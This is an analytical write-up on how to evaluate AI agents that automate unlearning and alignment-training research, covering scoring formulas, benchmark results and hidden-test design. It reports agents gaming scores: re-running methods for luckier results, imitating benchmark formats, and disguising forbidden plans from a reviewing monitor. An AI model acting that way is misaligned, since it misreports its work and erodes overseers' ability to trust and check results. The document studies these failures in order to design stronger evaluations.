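F is forgetting quality, which measures how closely unlearned models match models retrained without the forget set. RA is accuracy on the retain set, and TA is accuracy on test images. The letter u stands for the unlearned model and r for the retrained one.

Suppose the retrained model's accuracy is 98 per cent on the retain set and 90 per cent on the test images. A careful method with F = 0.10 and accuracies of 96 and 88 per cent scores 0.10 × 0.980 × 0.978 = 0.096. A rougher method with F = 0.13 and accuracies of 85 and 78 per cent scores 0.13 × 0.867 × 0.867 = 0.098. The rougher method scores higher, although its accuracy is 11 points lower on the retain set and 10 points lower on the test images.

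Multiplying the ratios heavily penalises a model that has collapsed. A classifier that guessed among ten groups would have both ratios near 0.1, which would cut its score about a hundredfold, whereas the plain average in SemEval-2025 would have given a collapsed model a respectable total. The product penalises narrow damage less. If one age group supplied 2 per cent of the images and the model misclassified all of them, each ratio would fall by about 2 per cent, and a 4 per cent rise in F would offset this.

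*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to AI agents as one of seven research competitions. An agent had up to 50 steps and five hours per trial. It developed its method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects and animals. The evaluators then took the version that scored best in development and tested it on the faces. They set the supplied baseline at 0 and the best human entry at 100, and reported the best of eight trials.

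| Language model | Score | Change from the baseline's raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.2 | +3.8% |
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 5.6 | +3.5% |
| o3-mini | 3.6 | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −18.0 | −11.1% |
| GPT-4o with an idea from human experts | 6.8 | +4.2% |
| GPT-4o with an idea from another agent | 11.8 | +7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −94.7 | −58.6% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is weak evidence of what current agents can do, but the failures are still informative. Claude's method ran gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuned on the retain set. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues suspect that separating the two steps kept the method from balancing forgetting against retention. The published score can't confirm this, since a 59 per cent fall could come from forgetting quality alone or from both accuracy ratios dropping by about 36 per cent. Reporting the three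 factors separately would have distinguished these cases.

Claude and GPT-4o each produced at least one method that beat the baseline in development, but none of their methods beat it on the test. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues call this overfitting. The change from objects to faces could also explain it, because a learning rate that suits one dataset may not suit another. Under either explanation, an evaluator who saw only the development score would have reported progress.

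Asking another language model to review the method would not have been a good substitute for testing it. Across all seven tasks, the correlation between a method's measured performance and a model's rating of its originality was −0.06. Reviewers also often gave favourable ratings to methods that did worse than the baseline.

### A pass-or-fail check on general ability

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made retention a condition for acceptance, not part of the score. Their agents trained small open models to stop unwanted behavior, such as deception, flattery or obeying instructions hidden in a document, rather than to unlearn knowledge. But the evaluation problem is similar, because the training has to change one thing and leave the rest of the model alone.

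Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and ran MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval. It disqualified the method if the trained model's 95 per cent interval on any of these three lay entirely below the base model's. The largest fall that can pass is therefore about twice the half-width of one interval:

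$$d_{\max} \approx 2 \times 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is accuracy and n the number of questions. The next table assumes an accuracy of 60 per cent.

| Test | Questions | Largest fall that passes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and IFEval, as used | 200 each | 13.6 |
| MMLU, as used | 300 | 11.1 |
| A larger sample, for comparison | 500 | 8.6 |
| The full MMLU, for comparison | 14,042 | 1.6 |

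Chen and colleagues give almost the same range, roughly 11 to 13 points, and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. On IFEval, a method with a true loss of 10 points would pass the check about three times in four, and one with a true loss of 20 points would pass about one time in ten.

In their final models, IFEval fell for all ten behaviors, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, and all ten falls were allowed. MMLU was flat or higher in eight cases and GSM8K in seven, but GSM8K fell by 10 points for the model trained against reward hacking. None of the IFEval falls is conclusive alone, but if training had no effect, the probability of ten falls out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The ten runs shared five base models, so they aren't fully independent. Counting each base model once raises that probability to 1 in 32.

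The check could have been much stricter using the same answers. It flagged a fall only when two intervals did not overlap, which is more lenient than testing the difference directly. On 200 questions, a direct test would flag a fall as small as 9.6 points. Because every model answered the same questions, a paired comparison was also possible, and it would flag a fall as small as 5.3 points if 15 per cent of the answers changed.

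The check would have rejected the Qwen model that scored zero on GSM8K after NPO. But it would probably have passed the RMU version of Zephyr on MMLU, because a random sample of 300 MMLU questions contains only three or four on virology.

The three projects treat retention differently, and an agent that maximises the score has a different incentive under each design.

| Design | Effect of a small retention loss | Main weakness |
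|---|---|---|
| Forgetting score with a written request (FML-bench) | None that the paper establishes | Any loss may pass |
| Forgetting multiplied by retention (NeurIPS 2023) | Lowers the score in proportion | More forgetting can pay for the loss |
| Pass-or-fail check (Chen and colleagues) | None until the threshold | The agent can use the whole margin |

The agents in the third project may have thought of the margin in this way. In a shared note on sycophancy, one of them recommended changing the training data as an easy way to "buy back capability margin". This approach is reasonable under a pass-or-fail rule, but a generous threshold then encourages agents to accept some loss of capability.

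### What the hidden tests covered

Each behavior had a hidden safety benchmark, stored under a user account that the agents' processes could not read. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw their questions, and they did not know which benchmark was hidden. For all ten behaviors, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests, so it was no longer independent evidence for the methods chosen. They recognised this and did not use another test, Petri, to make the selection. In Petri, a language model invents scenarios and talks with the trained model to provoke the unwanted behavior. The selected methods did better than the base model in almost every comparison.

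This evidence all concerns the behavior the agents were trying to fix. Chen and colleagues measured retention only on mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, with no hidden benchmark, and they warn that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. For the ten main models, they report no tests of, for example, translation, programming or long conversations. The safety results can't show whether these abilities survived, because a model can become more honest and also worse at programming.

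### Observed exploitation and inferred risk

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating by having a monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Some fell into more than one category:

- **Repeated runs.** In 26 cases, an agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. One of these reached the top three on its leaderboard.
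- **Copied formats.** In ten cases, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. In one, the agent planned to describe its formatting exercises as generic so that the monitor would not connect them with IFEval, one of the three retention tests.
- **Misleading descriptions.** In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals.

No flagged method became a reported result. The count is a lower limit because the monitor was a Claude model and could have missed tricks that would fool a similar model.

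The IFEval case matters most here because the agent was working on the retention score. A milder version appears in the best method against deception. Its description openly says that it uses checkable formatting rules like IFEval's to build training examples meant to protect instruction following. The IFEval score still fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The loss could be larger for instructions that no program can check, such as a request to keep a gentle tone, but nobody measured it.

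There is no direct evidence on whether an agent will raise an unlearning score by sacrificing an untested skill, because none of the three projects tested an agent's unlearned language model on skills outside its score. The risk is still an inference from the damage found in models from ordinary unlearning research, the statistical effect of selecting for high scores, and the small amount of cheating described above.

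### Does an objective benchmark make the work safe to automate?

Chen and colleagues call their kind of task comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. They contrast it with the tasks discussed in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues. That paper argues that automated safety research could produce convincing but "catastrophically misleading" assessments even if no agent intends to deceive. The danger arises in tasks that lack clear criteria for success and where human judgement is systematically flawed.

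Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why agents could make this worse than human researchers do. Optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents make mistakes that don't look like human ones. They may rely on arguments people can't evaluate. And agents that share weights and training data may all make the same mistake.

The two papers agree more than this suggests, since Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to tasks that are hard to supervise. Unlearning seems to be partly such a task. A drop in accuracy on a fixed set of hazardous questions can be measured objectively, but checking that the model kept everything else requires somebody to decide which skills to test. A benchmark removes human error from the scoring, but people can still choose the wrong questions, and no benchmark can confirm that the list of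 skills is complete.

Two of the four reasons apply directly to retention. One is that a reviewer who sees only the scores will miss damage outside the tests. The other is that agents converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods that Chen and colleagues collected trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation. If a popular method damages a skill that nobody tests, five agents recommending it do not provide five independent pieces of evidence in its favour.

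Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but do not measure how often such assessments would occur. Chen and colleagues report measurements, but only of what their benchmarks cover. They make a strong case for using automation to find candidate methods, but a weak one for using it to certify that a candidate left the rest of the model intact.

### What to withhold and what to test afterwards

The agent needs a written boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep. Without one, it can't tell damage from success. It also needs some retention questions for development. The evaluator should withhold the following:

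- **A second retention set**, with different subjects and formats from the first. The agent may know that it exists but not what it covers. The version of IFEval that Chen and colleagues used leaves out five of the 25 kinds of instruction, and omitted categories like these make a cheap hidden test.
- **Answers and results for single questions.** The agent should receive only totals, because question-by-question feedback shows it which items to repair.
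- **Access to the scoring process.** A separate account should hold the hidden data and run the evaluation, as in Chen and colleagues' design.
- **The final test.** Nobody should use it to choose between methods, and it should run once.

The visible check should also accept a method only if the 95 per cent interval for the paired loss lies below a stated limit. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues used, a method passes unless the test proves a loss, so a smaller test is easier to pass. Under the proposed rule, with a limit of 3 points and 10 per cent of answers changing at random, a harmless method needs about 870 questions for an 80 per cent chance of passing. More good methods would fail a smaller test, which gives the developer a reason to run a larger one.

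After the search, the evaluator should retrain the winning method with several new random seeds. Chen and colleagues note that their best result is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Repeated runs were also the most common form of cheating. The evaluator should then test the retrained models on the hidden retention set, written questions on adjacent knowledge, mixed prompts and a random sample of ordinary requests, and ask the original model the same questions.

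The evaluator can also estimate ρ from the agent's rejected attempts, by saving them, testing a random selection on the hidden retention set, and correlating visible score with hidden loss. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 candidates. One FML-bench run has 100 steps, but some fail and successive attempts resemble each other, so it is better to draw candidates from several runs. A clearly positive correlation would mean that the visible score favours methods that damage hidden skills. The evaluator should then add those skills to the score and write a new hidden set before starting another search.
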